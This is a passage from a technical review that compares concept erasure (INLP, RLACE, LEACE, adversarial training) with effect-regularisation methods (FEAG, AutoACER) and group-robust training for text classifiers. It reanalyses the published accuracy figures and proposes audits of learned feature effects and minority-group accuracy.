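Before the edit, anyone could read the feature from t, but the learned effect was exactly zero, so a penalty with a target of zero would have had nothing to correct. LEACE deletes t, but it also has to replace s with s − 0.6t, because s averages 0.6 in texts with the feature and −0.6 in texts without it. After the edit, adding the feature to a text lowers the probability by 0.27, so LEACE has made the classifier respond to a feature it previously ignored.

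The edit also weakens the evidence about sentiment. For texts that follow the correlation, the distance from the decision boundary falls from 1 to 0.4. If the feature agreed with the label in 95% of texts, the distance would be 0.1, and a little noise would put many of these texts on the wrong side. Retraining the last layer would help in this simple example, where every s still has the right sign, but it can't recover a signal that is too small relative to the noise.

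Comparing only texts with the same label avoids this problem. All positive texts have the same s, so only t would need to be removed. One version of INLP does this by training the attribute classifier in each round on texts with one randomly chosen label. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used it on tweets, with dialect as the attribute. When dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated, INLP lowered accuracy on sentiment only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because dialect now helped predict sentiment in the test tweets. But 67% is well below the 75% that the edited classifier reached without the correlation, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too. It did, however, narrow the gap between dialects in the share of same-sentiment tweets classified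 correctly, from 0.45 to 0.15.

Removing an attribute can also change the output very little. When Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues applied RLACE to a BERT model trained on the profession task, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 96.9% to 54.6%. But the gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognised their profession only fell from 0.123 to 0.117. They concluded that the link between how well gender can be recovered and unequal treatment is not clear-cut.

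### Why a probe is a poor guide

INLP and adversarial training both rely on a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute, to locate the attribute in the representation. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this reliance on a probe can fail even under conditions that favour the probe. They assume that the representation keeps task and attribute features in separate blocks, and that the attribute features alone identify the attribute with 100% accuracy.

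A probe trained for the largest margin may still use the task features, even when it could classify the attribute perfectly without them. Suppose the attribute is gender and the task is to predict a profession. The people nearest the probe's boundary are the hardest to classify by gender. If profession happens to go with gender among just those few, giving weight to the profession features moves all of them further from the boundary, which increases the margin.

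INLP then removes the tilted direction. Take two people with the same profession value, 1, and gender values of 2 and −2. A correct probe would have weights (0, 1), and removing that direction would delete gender and leave profession unchanged. With weights of (0.6, 0.8), the projection changes their profession values to −0.32 and 1.6. A classifier that used only profession would have treated these two people alike before the projection, but now puts them on opposite sides of its boundary. More rounds don't repair this, because each one removes another direction, and a second round would leave nothing in this two-number example.

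To test this on real text, Kumar, Tan and Sharma trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of the attribute, so that the classifiers could not learn to use it. A good removal method should not change such a classifier. On MNLI, with negation words as the attribute, INLP reduced it to random guessing at every level of correlation above zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early wasn't safe either. On synthetic sentences with a correlation of κ = 0.8, the classifier's ΔProb was about 25% by the time its accuracy began to drop, higher than before INLP.

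Adversarial training has a related weakness. Several encoders may reduce the adversary to chance accuracy while the task head classifies every example correctly. If one that still uses some gender information has a larger margin on the task, training will lead to that encoder. In the experiments, adversarial training reduced dependence on negation in MNLI, but substantial dependence remained, and on the tweets it did no better than standard training. It also made a classifier that had not used the attribute start to use it. The measure was accuracy on the minority group, relative to that of a classifier trained without access to the correlation.

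An attacker can also score well because the attribute correlates with the task label. If sentiment and dialect agree in 80% of tweets, a representation that encodes only sentiment predicts dialect with 80% accuracy. An adversary that lowers that accuracy to 50% does so by removing sentiment information. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by balancing their data, so their attackers had found real traces of the attributes, but the attacks could not show whether the task heads used those traces.

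The proofs assume a frozen representation and linear classifiers, but the experiments use RoBERTa without those restrictions. Abhinav Kumar and Amit Sharma, two of the paper's three authors, later developed AutoACER, which follows the paper's advice to work with predictions or counterfactual pairs. But AutoACER could fail the same test with a clean classifier. If the estimated effect of dialect is wrongly 0.3, a correctly signed penalty will train a classifier that ignored dialect to respond to it.

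LEACE uses no probe, so the proof about tilted boundaries doesn't apply to it. The example above shows that it can still mix the attribute into the task features, because equal averages are the wrong requirement when the label differs between the groups.

### Nonlinear erasure

Later work has focused on information that linear methods miss. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, stopped a chosen type of nonlinear classifier from predicting an attribute, but other types could still predict it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open. It points out that some earlier methods edit the representation with nonlinear functions, which may damage unrelated information. Erasure should be irreversible, but these functions start out reversible and become nearly irreversible only through training. Its own method trains a linear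 projection, which discards dimensions outright, to protect against nonlinear predictors as well.

*LEACE*, by contrast, argues that nonlinear methods may not be necessary, because networks seem to store many features linearly. It therefore applies linear erasure at every layer, a procedure called concept scrubbing.

Erasing dialect more thoroughly would not solve the problem of correlated labels. If a representation is completely independent of dialect, so is every prediction made from it. A classifier using that representation cannot be perfect when the dialects differ in their share of positive tweets, as with the comedy and horror reviews earlier. Effect regularisation with a target of zero does not have this limit, because a classifier can respond fully to sentiment and still make the same prediction for both dialect versions of a tweet.

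### The direct evidence from FEAG

Bansal and Sharma included INLP among FEAG's baselines. The table gives BERT's total accuracy, then its average group accuracy. FEAG(0) is the fairer comparison for INLP, since both are meant to remove the feature's influence.

| Data | Standard training | INLP | FEAG(0) | FEAG(ate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film scores | 89.0 / 56.3 | 58.8 / 56.8 | 89.3 / 68.0 | 89.4 / 63.4 |
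| CivilComments subsampled, "kill" | 79.4 / 65.2 | 78.6 / 64.8 | 78.9 / 65.9 | 79.7 / 66.3 |
| CivilComments semi-synthetic, added marker | 87.8 / 51.0 | 57.5 / 56.9 | 87.0 / 52.0 | 87.6 / 52.4 |

INLP lost about 30 points of total accuracy on two of the three datasets. On the semi-synthetic comments, it had the best average group accuracy of these four methods, but random guessing would score 50% on both that measure and total accuracy. With DistilBERT on the same data, the INLP classifier labelled over 99% of the comments harmless.

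The pattern fits the theory. INLP did little harm on the subsampled test comments, where the published group accuracies imply that "kill" and toxicity agree only about 60% of the time. The classifier nearly collapsed on the semi-synthetic comments and the IMDB reviews, where the feature and the label agree about 88% and 90% of the time, respectively.

INLP might have done better with a different set-up. Bansal and Sharma applied it to a finished classifier for 100 rounds, and they don't mention retraining the last layer, as the original procedure does. They also tried RLACE and report that it did about as well as INLP or worse, but they give no figures. This is surprising, since RLACE did far less damage than INLP on the biographies. They did not include LEACE as a baseline.

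Neither central paper tests an adversary with gradient reversal. Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma compared AutoACER with standard training, data augmentation and two other robust training methods, but not with an adversary or projection, so their experiments don't show that matching an effect works better than adversarial training. The separate results on dialect in tweets can't settle the question either, because adversarial training failed there on a measure based on minority accuracy, while AutoACER's advantage was in ΔProb.

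### What each approach needs

| | Adversarial training | INLP, RLACE and LEACE | Effect regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | Needed in training | Needed to find the directions | Needed, though a program can search for a word |
| Counterfactual texts | None | None | Needed for every feature |
| Access to the model | Must train the encoder | Can edit a frozen representation | Usually trains the encoder |
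| Stability | Poor with a strong adversary | LEACE is a fixed formula; INLP can erode the task | Ordinary training, but a strong penalty can flatten real differences between texts |
| Main settings | λ, and the size and number of adversaries | Rounds for INLP, directions for RLACE, almost none for LEACE | Target and strength |
| Non-zero target | No | No | Yes |

Weakening the adversary or stopping INLP early may keep part of a feature's influence, but neither setting corresponds to a particular effect. In the sentiment task, raising the adversary's weight λ from 1 to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the network predicted sentiment no better than chance. Effect regularisation is the only one of these approaches that lets a practitioner specify how much a feature, such as a film score, should still affect the prediction.

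A sentiment classifier that ignores dialect gives no protection when a company shares its representations, because the recipient can train a new classifier on them to predict dialect. The company should instead remove dialect from the representations, then test the removal by training several new classifiers, including nonlinear ones, to predict it. Removal may also be the only option when nobody can write believable counterfactuals. LEACE is a good method to try first because it takes little compute, but the practitioner should measure minority accuracy before and after, especially if the attribute is strongly correlated with the label.

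## Where the reported gains hold and where they fail

Bansal and Sharma state in their abstract that FEAG improves on standard training for the minority group and overall. Their results with real labels support this, but some of the gains are only a few texts. On film reviews, several simpler methods do much better than FEAG on the minority group.

### FEAG's datasets and competitors

Bansal and Sharma compared classifiers on semi-synthetic comments containing an added marker with a known effect on the label. For this comparison, they set the effect to 0.50 and the overlap to 5%, and used 7,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing.

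The subsampled comments keep their real labels, and the feature is the word "kill". Only 3% of the comments in CivilComments contain it, so Bansal and Sharma discarded 90% of the comments without it. Among the comments with "kill", they discarded 95% of those that a separate classifier predicted to be harmless, which strengthened the correlation between the word and toxicity. This left 5,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing.

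The IMDB set has 1,354 training reviews and 1,328 test reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative ones. It is the smallest of the three and has the strongest link between a real feature and the label.

Bansal and Sharma trained every method three times with different random seeds. Four of the competing methods matter most here:

- Token removal deletes the feature from the input.
- Product of experts trains a very small network, which tends to learn the shortcut, and combines its prediction with the main network's during training. The main network then gains less from learning the shortcut itself.
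- Subsampling discards training examples until the feature and the label are independent.
- GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) draws equally from all four combinations of feature and label, and gives extra weight to the groups with the highest loss.

The table gives BERT's total accuracy, then its average group accuracy, in per cent. FEAG(propensity) uses the propensity estimate as its target.

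| Method | Semi-synthetic comments | Subsampled comments, "kill" | IMDB, film scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8 / 51.0 | 79.4 / 65.2 | 89.0 / 56.3 |
| FEAG(ate) | 87.6 / 52.4 | 79.7 / 66.3 | 89.4 / 63.4 |
| FEAG(0) | 87.0 / 52.0 | 78.9 / 65.9 | 89.3 / 68.0 |
| FEAG(propensity) | 87.9 / 50.0 | 78.8 / 63.8 | 88.8 / 71.2 |
| Token removal | 82.8 / 61.2 | 78.4 / 66.0 | 78.7 / 76.8 |
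| Product of experts | 87.9 / 50.0 | 79.3 / 66.0 | 89.3 / 59.1 |
| Subsampling | 68.3 / 57.7 | 77.3 / 67.5 | 77.5 / 74.2 |
| GroupDRO | 66.0 / 59.7 | 73.2 / 67.1 | 82.3 / 73.4 |

FEAG(ate) had a higher average group accuracy than standard training on all three datasets, with both BERT and DistilBERT. With real labels, its total accuracy was also higher with both models, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Subsampling and GroupDRO helped the minority more on most of these tests, but lost 2 to 22 points of total accuracy with BERT. FEAG(ate) looks attractive when such a loss is unacceptable.

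### Where matching the estimate loses

On IMDB, average group accuracy was higher with a target of zero than with the estimated effect, and higher still with the propensity estimate. Token removal reached 76.8% but lowered total accuracy by ten points. According to the table's caption, FEAG(ate) and FEAG(0) have the highest average group accuracy, but the table shows higher figures for token removal, subsampling and GroupDRO.

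FEAG(ate) looks worse when the results are broken down by group. Bansal and Sharma motivated the method with the example of a negative review that contains a good score. FEAG(ate) classified only 15% of such reviews correctly, compared with 6% for standard training, 33% for FEAG(0) and 79% for token removal. Low accuracy was expected, because a classifier that matched the target of 0.53 on every review would misclassify all reviews of this kind.

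The three FEAG versions also don't rank in the expected order. The propensity estimate averaged 45 points, between zero and the Riesz estimate of 53, so the version that uses it should have an average group accuracy between 68.0% and 63.4%, but it reached 71.2%. Part of this may be noise, because the propensity estimate varied a lot between runs and FEAG flips labels at random. Even so, the results don't show the smooth control over the trade-off that Bansal and Sharma describe.

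On comments containing "kill", training the classifier to match the estimated effect did somewhat better than training it to match an effect of zero, FEAG(0), by 0.8 points in total accuracy and 0.4 in average group accuracy. Bansal and Sharma call FEAG(0) "substantially worse", which is too strong for differences this small. The choice of estimator mattered more. The propensity estimate was 36 points, more than twice the Riesz estimate, and the classifier trained with it labelled every harmless comment containing "kill" as toxic.

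FEAG(ate)'s lead over product of experts on this dataset depends on the model. With DistilBERT, product of experts did better, scoring 79.9% in total and 67.6% on average across groups, compared with 79.4% and 66.4% for FEAG(ate).

### A test that rewards the shortcut

On the semi-synthetic comments, a classifier that reads only the marker scores 87.94% in total, the highest figure for any method. Product of experts and FEAG(propensity) both reached it with BERT. The reason lies in how Bansal and Sharma drew the labels. If Y is the original label and T is 1 for "Treated", the probability that the new label is "toxic" is

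0.5Y + 0.5T

A comment marked "Treated" is always labelled "toxic" if it was originally toxic, and has a 50% chance of that label if it was harmless. A comment marked "Untreated" has a 50% chance of being labelled "toxic" if it was originally toxic, and no chance if it was harmless. Whatever the original label, then, "toxic" is at least 50% likely after "Treated" and at most 50% likely after "Untreated". Even someone who knew every original label could not expect to predict the new labels more accurately than someone who used only the marker.

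A classifier with exactly the right probabilities would therefore follow the marker in both groups, getting nearly all the majority right and nearly all the minority wrong. Its average group accuracy would be about 50%, which normally indicates that a classifier has learned only the shortcut. FEAG(ate)'s rise from 51.0% to 52.4% can't be evidence of a better match to the true effect, and token removal reaches 61.2% by ignoring a marker that does influence the label.

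An effect of 0.30 would have been a better test. A harmless comment marked "Treated" would then have a 30% chance of being labelled "toxic", so the correct classifier would need to use the text. Bansal and Sharma had already built a version with this effect to test their estimators.

### How many texts the gains represent

Bansal and Sharma don't report the size of each group, but one can infer it from the accuracies, which are averages over three runs. With BERT, every accuracy for harmless comments containing "kill" is a multiple of 1/138, which suggests 46 comments tested three times. Standard training got 8 of the 138 right (5.8%) and FEAG(ate) got 14 (10.1%), an improvement of about two comments per run.

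Those two comments raise the accuracy of one group by 4.3 points, which adds 1.1 points to the average across the four groups. That accounts for the whole gain in average group accuracy on this dataset, because the changes in the other three groups nearly cancel. The 0.3-point gain in total accuracy also corresponds to between two and three more comments classified correctly per run.

The reported spreads understate the uncertainty in such differences because they measure only how much the result varies between training runs, not how much it would change with other test comments. For a group of 46 comments and an accuracy near 10%, the standard error from the choice of comments alone is about 4 percentage points.

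The same inference gives 844 test comments rather than 2,000, and 1,168 test reviews rather than 1,328. Bansal and Sharma may have set the rest aside as the validation data they used to choose the best epoch.

The IMDB gains involve more texts. Each run had about 63 negative reviews with a high score and 77 positive ones without. FEAG(ate) raised the number classified correctly from about 4 to 10 in the first group and from 16 to 33 in the second. It also got about 19 more majority reviews wrong, so the net gain was about five reviews. These results are reasonable evidence of better minority accuracy but weak evidence of better total accuracy.

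These group sizes also show that standard BERT gained little accuracy from the prose. A classifier that used only the score would classify 88.0% of the test reviews correctly, one point less than standard BERT. In contrast, the standard BERT that Ravuru and Srivastava trained for UNMASK reached 92.1% on ordinary IMDB reviews. Bansal and Sharma's BERT had little training data and read at most 256 tokens of each review, which may have made it rely unusually heavily on the score. With more data, standard training might overweight the score less and leave FEAG less to correct.

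### Reweighted groups are not a new domain

Bansal and Sharma built their test sets the same way as their training sets, with the same correlation between feature and label. Average group accuracy estimates how a classifier would do if all four groups were equally common. That change in group frequencies is a narrow distribution shift, because the texts within each group stay the same. Nobody tested FEAG's classifiers on product reviews, for example, or on comments from another website.

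The table shows what the accuracy on IMDB would be for different shares of minority reviews, calculated from the inferred group sizes and assuming that only the share changes. The 12% column corresponds to the actual test set.

| Method | 5% minority | 12% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.9 | 89.0 | 73.6 | 56.6 |
| FEAG(ate) | 94.0 | 89.4 | 77.4 | 64.0 |
| FEAG(0) | 93.2 | 89.3 | 79.4 | 68.3 |
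| FEAG(propensity) | 92.0 | 88.8 | 80.7 | 71.6 |
| Token removal | 79.1 | 78.7 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Of these five, FEAG(ate) has the highest accuracy only when the minority share is between about 10% and 12.5%. Standard training does better below that range, and FEAG(0) does better above it. The exact limits depend on a handful of reviews, but broadly, matching the estimate helped most when the test data resembled the training data, and depending less on the score helped once the correlation weakened.

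This fits the argument that standard training is underspecified, since information about the effect can improve accuracy even without a shift. It gives less support to using the estimated effect to protect against a large shift. The results for token removal barely change across the table, so it would be the safer choice for someone who expects scores to become unreliable but doesn't know by how much.

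### Whether the classifiers learned their targets

FEAG is meant to control the learned effect, but Bansal and Sharma don't report this effect for the finished FEAG classifiers. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of it, because a classifier can become more accurate on the minority group without its learned effect coming close to the target.

The group accuracies allow a rough check. The next table shows how often each method classified test reviews as positive, separately for reviews with and without a high score.

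| | With a high score | Without one | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual labels | 88.9% | 12.9% | 76 |
| Standard training | 99.2% | 4.0% | 95 |
| FEAG(ate) | 97.7% | 9.5% | 88 |
| FEAG(0) | 93.9% | 10.7% | 83 |
| Token removal | 70.5% | 24.6% | 46 |

Reviews with high scores also tend to have favourable prose, so these differences are not learned effects. Token removal gives a rough estimate of the difference the prose alone would produce, which is 46 points. If FEAG(0) had made BERT ignore the score, its difference should be near that. It is 83 points, which exceeds even the difference in the actual labels, so the score almost certainly kept much of its influence.

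A likely cause is the low weight on the counterfactual copies, which leaves most of the correlation in the training data. "FEAG(0)" and "FEAG(ate)" are therefore better understood as two strengths of correction than as classifiers with effects of 0 and 0.53. Switching the marker in the test reviews and averaging the change in the prediction would be enough to measure their actual effects.

### AutoACER's results

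Kumar and colleagues did measure the response to the switch, as ΔProb, along with average group accuracy. They varied the strength of the correlation, κ, from 0.5 to 0.99. Apart from standard training, they compared AutoACER with Mouli and Ribeiro's method, which augments the data for attributes that it detects as spurious, and with two others:

- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, gives extra weight to the training examples it got wrong, and trains again.
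- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs several subsets of data in which the correlation differs, and favours predictors that work equally well in all of them.

One of the datasets, MNIST34, contains images of the handwritten digits 3 and 4 in red or green. The label depends on the combination of digit and colour, and the spurious attribute is whether the image is rotated. Kumar and colleagues present most of the results as graphs, so the table gives rankings.

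| Data | Average group accuracy | ΔProb |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences, praise and criticism hidden | AutoACER highest at every κ | AutoACER lowest |
| MNIST34 | All similar, except that JTT was worse | AutoACER much the lowest |
| Tweets, dialect | Mouli and Ribeiro's method highest; AutoACER similar to standard training, JTT and IRM | AutoACER lowest |
| Comments: race, gender and religion | AutoACER similar to Mouli and Ribeiro's method and above standard training | At most 0.10 for every method; AutoACER close to zero |

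The results on the synthetic sentences support the argument against sorting attributes into "spurious" and "not spurious". Mouli and Ribeiro's method stopped detecting the film genre as spurious once κ reached about 0.8, and from that point it was no different from standard training. When Kumar and colleagues also applied it to the fruit or flowers, which do affect the label, it marked them as spurious. IRM depended less on the genre than the other competing methods, but had a lower average group accuracy.

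The accuracy gain is clear only on these sentences, where the classifier had little else to use. With the praise and criticism removed, a classifier that uses only the fruit or flowers gets 64.5% of labels right, so a model can easily come to rely on the genre. A tweet usually contains many other signs of its sentiment. Kumar and colleagues suggest this is one reason Mouli and Ribeiro's method detected dialect correctly, and it would also explain why reducing the dependence on dialect improved accuracy so little. On the images, too, ΔProb is much lower but accuracy is no better.

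Scores at different values of κ are not comparable. On the synthetic sentences, the same classifier that reads only the fruit or flowers would have an average group accuracy of 64.5% at κ = 0.5 and about 77% at κ = 0.99. Its accuracy is higher at 0.99 because the minority there consists largely of sentences in which the fruit or flowers decided the label, which it classifies easily. For tweets and comments, Kumar and colleagues raised κ by shrinking the minority, which also shrank the training set, and they warn against comparing the settings.

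The minority also becomes very small. The tweet data have 10,000 examples, with a fifth reserved for testing. If the test sets have the same correlation as the training sets, then at κ = 0.99 there are at most about 20 minority tweets and 10 or fewer minority comments to test on. With 20 tweets and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so at the strongest correlations the graphs could easily fail to show a real difference or show a false one.

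The low values of ΔProb are harder to attribute to chance, because they appear in every dataset. But they don't always match the estimated effects that the method uses as targets. At κ = 0.99, both estimates of the effect of race on toxicity round to 0.3, so a classifier that matched its target would have a ΔProb near 0.3. AutoACER missed this target, with a ΔProb close to zero, although Kumar and colleagues wanted that outcome because they expected the true effect to be zero. It missed the deliberately wrong targets in the same way.

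For the comments, Kumar and colleagues selected the model to report using a score that rewards a low ΔProb, the same score they used in their tests of wrong targets. On the other datasets, they also tried selecting by overall validation accuracy and got similar rankings, so the selection method is not the main explanation for the results there.

The competing methods were tuned over fewer settings. The search for AutoACER covered four penalty strengths and 20 epochs. For JTT on tweets it covered two weights and ten epochs, and on the images Kumar and colleagues tried only one strength for IRM. JTT's initial classifier also trained for ten epochs on tweets. By then BERT may classify almost every training tweet correctly, which leaves few mistakes for JTT to upweight. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments tests for a similar reason, because BERT made errors on only about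 3% of the examples.

### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests of either method are hard to find. Frees and Pollack compared their effect estimates with FEAG's, but did not compare the accuracy of the resulting classifiers. Other work called causal regularisation often has a different aim. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) adds a loss term based on the probability that the features a network learned are necessary and sufficient for the label. On Yelp reviews, accuracy on the worst group rose gradually as the term's weight increased from 0.001 to 0.5, though according to the paper, more weight is not always better. *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) predicts medical outcomes and treats a method called CASTLE as the leading existing causal regulariser.

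UNMASK is the most useful comparison for text, although it includes neither FEAG nor AutoACER. In it, Ravuru and Srivastava compared a range of debiasing methods with BERT and found that the ranking depended on the task. A version of product of experts did best on HANS, which tests for shortcuts in sentence pairs, gaining 12.6 points over standard training. On CivilComments, the same method raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 64.7%. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups, raised it to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%.

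These figures aren't comparable with FEAG's, because the groups are different and Ravuru and Srivastava had about 269,000 training comments. But if the ranking of established methods changes between two tasks, FEAG's rank in the tests on film scores and "kill" is weak evidence of its rank elsewhere. Deep feature reweighting would be a natural comparison in any future test, both because of its result here and because it retrains the last layer without counterfactual texts.

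### What separates success from failure

With real labels, FEAG's gains were larger where standard training had overweighted the feature more. The gap in this table is the learned effect after standard training minus the Riesz estimate.

| Feature and model | Gap (points) | Gain in average group accuracy from FEAG(ate) (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill", BERT | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| "Kill", DistilBERT | 3.9 | 1.4 |
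| Film scores, DistilBERT | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| Film scores, BERT | 19.4 | 7.1 |

In each case the gain is between a third and a half of the gap. This pattern could be a coincidence, since it rests on four results from two datasets, and the group accuracies for "kill" with DistilBERT imply a gain of 1.1, not the 1.4 calculated from the printed average. But the relationship makes sense, and a practitioner can compute the gap before training a FEAG classifier. If the gap is two or three points, there is little to correct. The semi-synthetic comments don't fit the pattern because the correct classifier for them does not need to predict against the marker.

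The strong correlations that these methods are meant to correct also make the effect harder to estimate. Kumar and colleagues' estimates for dialect rose from about zero to above 0.3 as κ increased, so matching is least reliable on the data that most needs correcting. Overlap determines how much of this error an estimator can remove. All of FEAG's published classifiers were trained on data in which a noticeable number of texts go against the correlation. Negative reviews with a high score, for instance, make up about 5% of the IMDB test set. Bansal and Sharma report no classifier trained at 1% overlap, where their DistilBERT estimates were least accurate.

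The effect also has to be stable across texts and over time. FEAG flips labels at random, which would suit an effect of similar size in every comment. But the effect of a film score varies with the review's prose, and FEAG(ate) failed on most of the reviews where the prose should have outweighed the score. If people on another site use scores differently, the estimate from the original site is the wrong target there.

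The clearest successes used clean edits. Bansal and Sharma switched a marker, and Kumar and colleagues generated both versions of each synthetic sentence by rule. To change dialect, a language model rewrote whole tweets, and AutoACER was no more accurate than standard training. A clean edit doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy, as the results on rotated images show. Neither paper shows that matching a nonzero effect improves a classifier when the edit rewrites natural text, which is the situation most practitioners would face.

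## Checking the trained classifier and choosing among alternatives

A classifier trained with a penalty or with extra copies of the training data may not have the intended learned effect, so the practitioner has to measure that effect. The audit below starts with this measurement because the later results are hard to interpret without it.

### An audit on fresh texts

To measure the learned effect, the practitioner can switch the feature in each of a few hundred held-out texts and average f(X, 1) − f(X, 0). If the target is 0.10 and the average is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.02, the correction was too weak, and the practitioner should increase the penalty's strength or the weight of the copies. An effect with the wrong sign suggests a mistake in the order of subtraction. The test edits should come from a different method than the training edits, since a classifier can adapt to the artifacts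 of a single editing method.

A test with too few pairs can miss a real dependence. Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that BERT did not depend on "always" or "every" followed by "never" or "no", but they had only 27 pairs for that pattern. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 7 points on average, slightly more than removing either of two patterns that passed the test with at least 75 pairs each. They calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use this pattern. With the same variation between texts, 200 pairs would reduce the standard error from about 4.5 points to 1.7.

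Grouping the same pairs by the classifier's prediction without the feature shows how the average change and its standard deviation vary across contexts. For dialect, every change should be close to zero, so an average of 0.00 is still a bad result if the standard deviation is 0.20. Penalising the change for each text separately would help. For "8/10", it is a bad result if the prediction jumps by the same large amount in plainly negative reviews as in ambiguous ones. The remedy is to set a separate target for each kind of review, or to target a constant difference in log-odds. Rewording alone also causes some spread, which can be measured using paraphrases of the same texts.

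**Accuracy in each group.** A smaller learned effect doesn't guarantee a better classifier. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on MNLI, the model's response to their edits shrank by 62%, but its accuracy on the worst group fell from 62% to 38%.

Group accuracies should be reported with counts and confidence intervals. That worst group has only 87 sentence pairs. With RoBERTa, three debiasing methods averaged 67 correct and standard training averaged 62. The 95% interval for 67 out of 87 is 67% to 85%, which includes the 71% for standard training. Counting the texts that only one of two classifiers gets right is more informative. If only the new classifier is right on 8 texts and only the old one is right on 3, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. In that case, the practitioner needs more minority texts before changing anything else.

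It also matters which groups lose accuracy. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava tested product of experts with features from UNMASK and with features from simpler searches. With UNMASK's features, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones. Averaged over the 16 groups, accuracy differed by less than 0.6 points. A pattern like this may only mean that the classifier has become more reluctant to call anything toxic, so the practitioner should adjust the decision thresholds before comparing classifiers.

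**A changed or reversed correlation.** This check measures accuracy at several minority shares, as in the earlier table for film scores, up to a complete reversal of the correlation. If the learned effect looked right but accuracy falls steeply, this suggests that the classifier has started relying on a related word, such as "murder" in place of "kill". Adding that word to the feature may help. Some decline is acceptable when the feature has a real effect, because even a classifier that weights "8/10" correctly will get some minority reviews wrong.

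That calculation doesn't change the texts within each group, so the audit also needs data from another source. Overall accuracy can hide failure on the new data. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!*, tested toxicity classifiers trained on tweets on 6,000 sentences that people had written to fool such classifiers. Only 600 were toxic, so calling every sentence harmless would score 90%, and standard RoBERTa scored about 92%. If a classifier passes the other checks but fails this one, annotators should label both versions of about 200 texts from the new source. If the label effect is different there, the classifier needs a new target. If the effect is the same, the classifier probably relies on some other shortcut.

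### Why validation accuracy favours the shortcut

Practitioners often train several versions and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. Suppose 5% of the validation texts belong to the minority. A version that classifies 99% of the majority and 30% of the minority correctly scores 95.6%. It would be chosen over a version that gets 96% of the majority and 80% of the minority right, which scores 95.2%, because one point of majority accuracy counts as much as 19 points of minority accuracy.

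Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, measured how much this lowers worst-group accuracy on photographs of land and water birds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. Their method, JTT, reached 86.7% on the worst group when they chose its settings by worst-group validation accuracy, but 62.5% when they chose them by average accuracy. On a hair colour task, the figures were 81.1% and 40.6%. Choosing by average accuracy tended to lead to longer training and weaker regularisation.

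The validation set can be fairly small. JTT reached 86.9% with 119 bird photographs for validation, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number. For effect matching, a reasonable rule is to discard every version whose learned effect is far from the target, then choose among the rest by average accuracy across groups, weighted by each group's expected share in use. Choosing by worst-group accuracy alone would favour too low a target for a feature like "8/10".

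### GroupDRO, JTT and last-layer retraining

The main alternatives work on groups of examples and need no counterfactual texts. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ, max over g: E[ℓ(f(Z), Y) | group g]

where θ is the network's parameters. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train it by giving each group a weight. At each step, they take an example, multiply its group's weight by exp(η × loss), rescale the weights to sum to 1, and multiply the gradient by the group's new weight. Take two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η = 0.1. After one update for each, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525, and the difference keeps growing until the losses even out.

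GroupDRO fails if the network fits the training data perfectly, because no group then has a high loss. When BERT was trained to near-perfect training accuracy on MNLI, its test accuracy on the worst group was 66.4% with GroupDRO and 65.7% with standard training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, GroupDRO reached 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for standard training, but its average accuracy was 1.4 points lower. Giving small groups a fixed higher weight did not raise worst-group accuracy on MNLI (64.8%). GroupDRO also needs a group label for every training text.

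JTT, which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, needs group labels only for validation. The mistakes should include many minority examples. On CivilComments they included 97% of the worst group, and worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 69.3%. On MNLI they included 67% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of all the mistakes, so most of the extra weight went to other examples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, and average accuracy fell by 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues also report that balancing the labels works about as well as GroupDRO on CivilComments, so it is worth trying first for toxicity classification.

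Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), assumes that the network has already learned the features needed for the task. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on bird photographs in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. DFR therefore refits only that layer, using logistic regression on a small balanced set.

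The assumption can fail because networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. Ravuru and Srivastava found that DFR's original recipe was also unstable with BERT on MNLI. Its ordinary accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% or 79.7%, depending on the random seed, whereas standard training averaged 84.6%.

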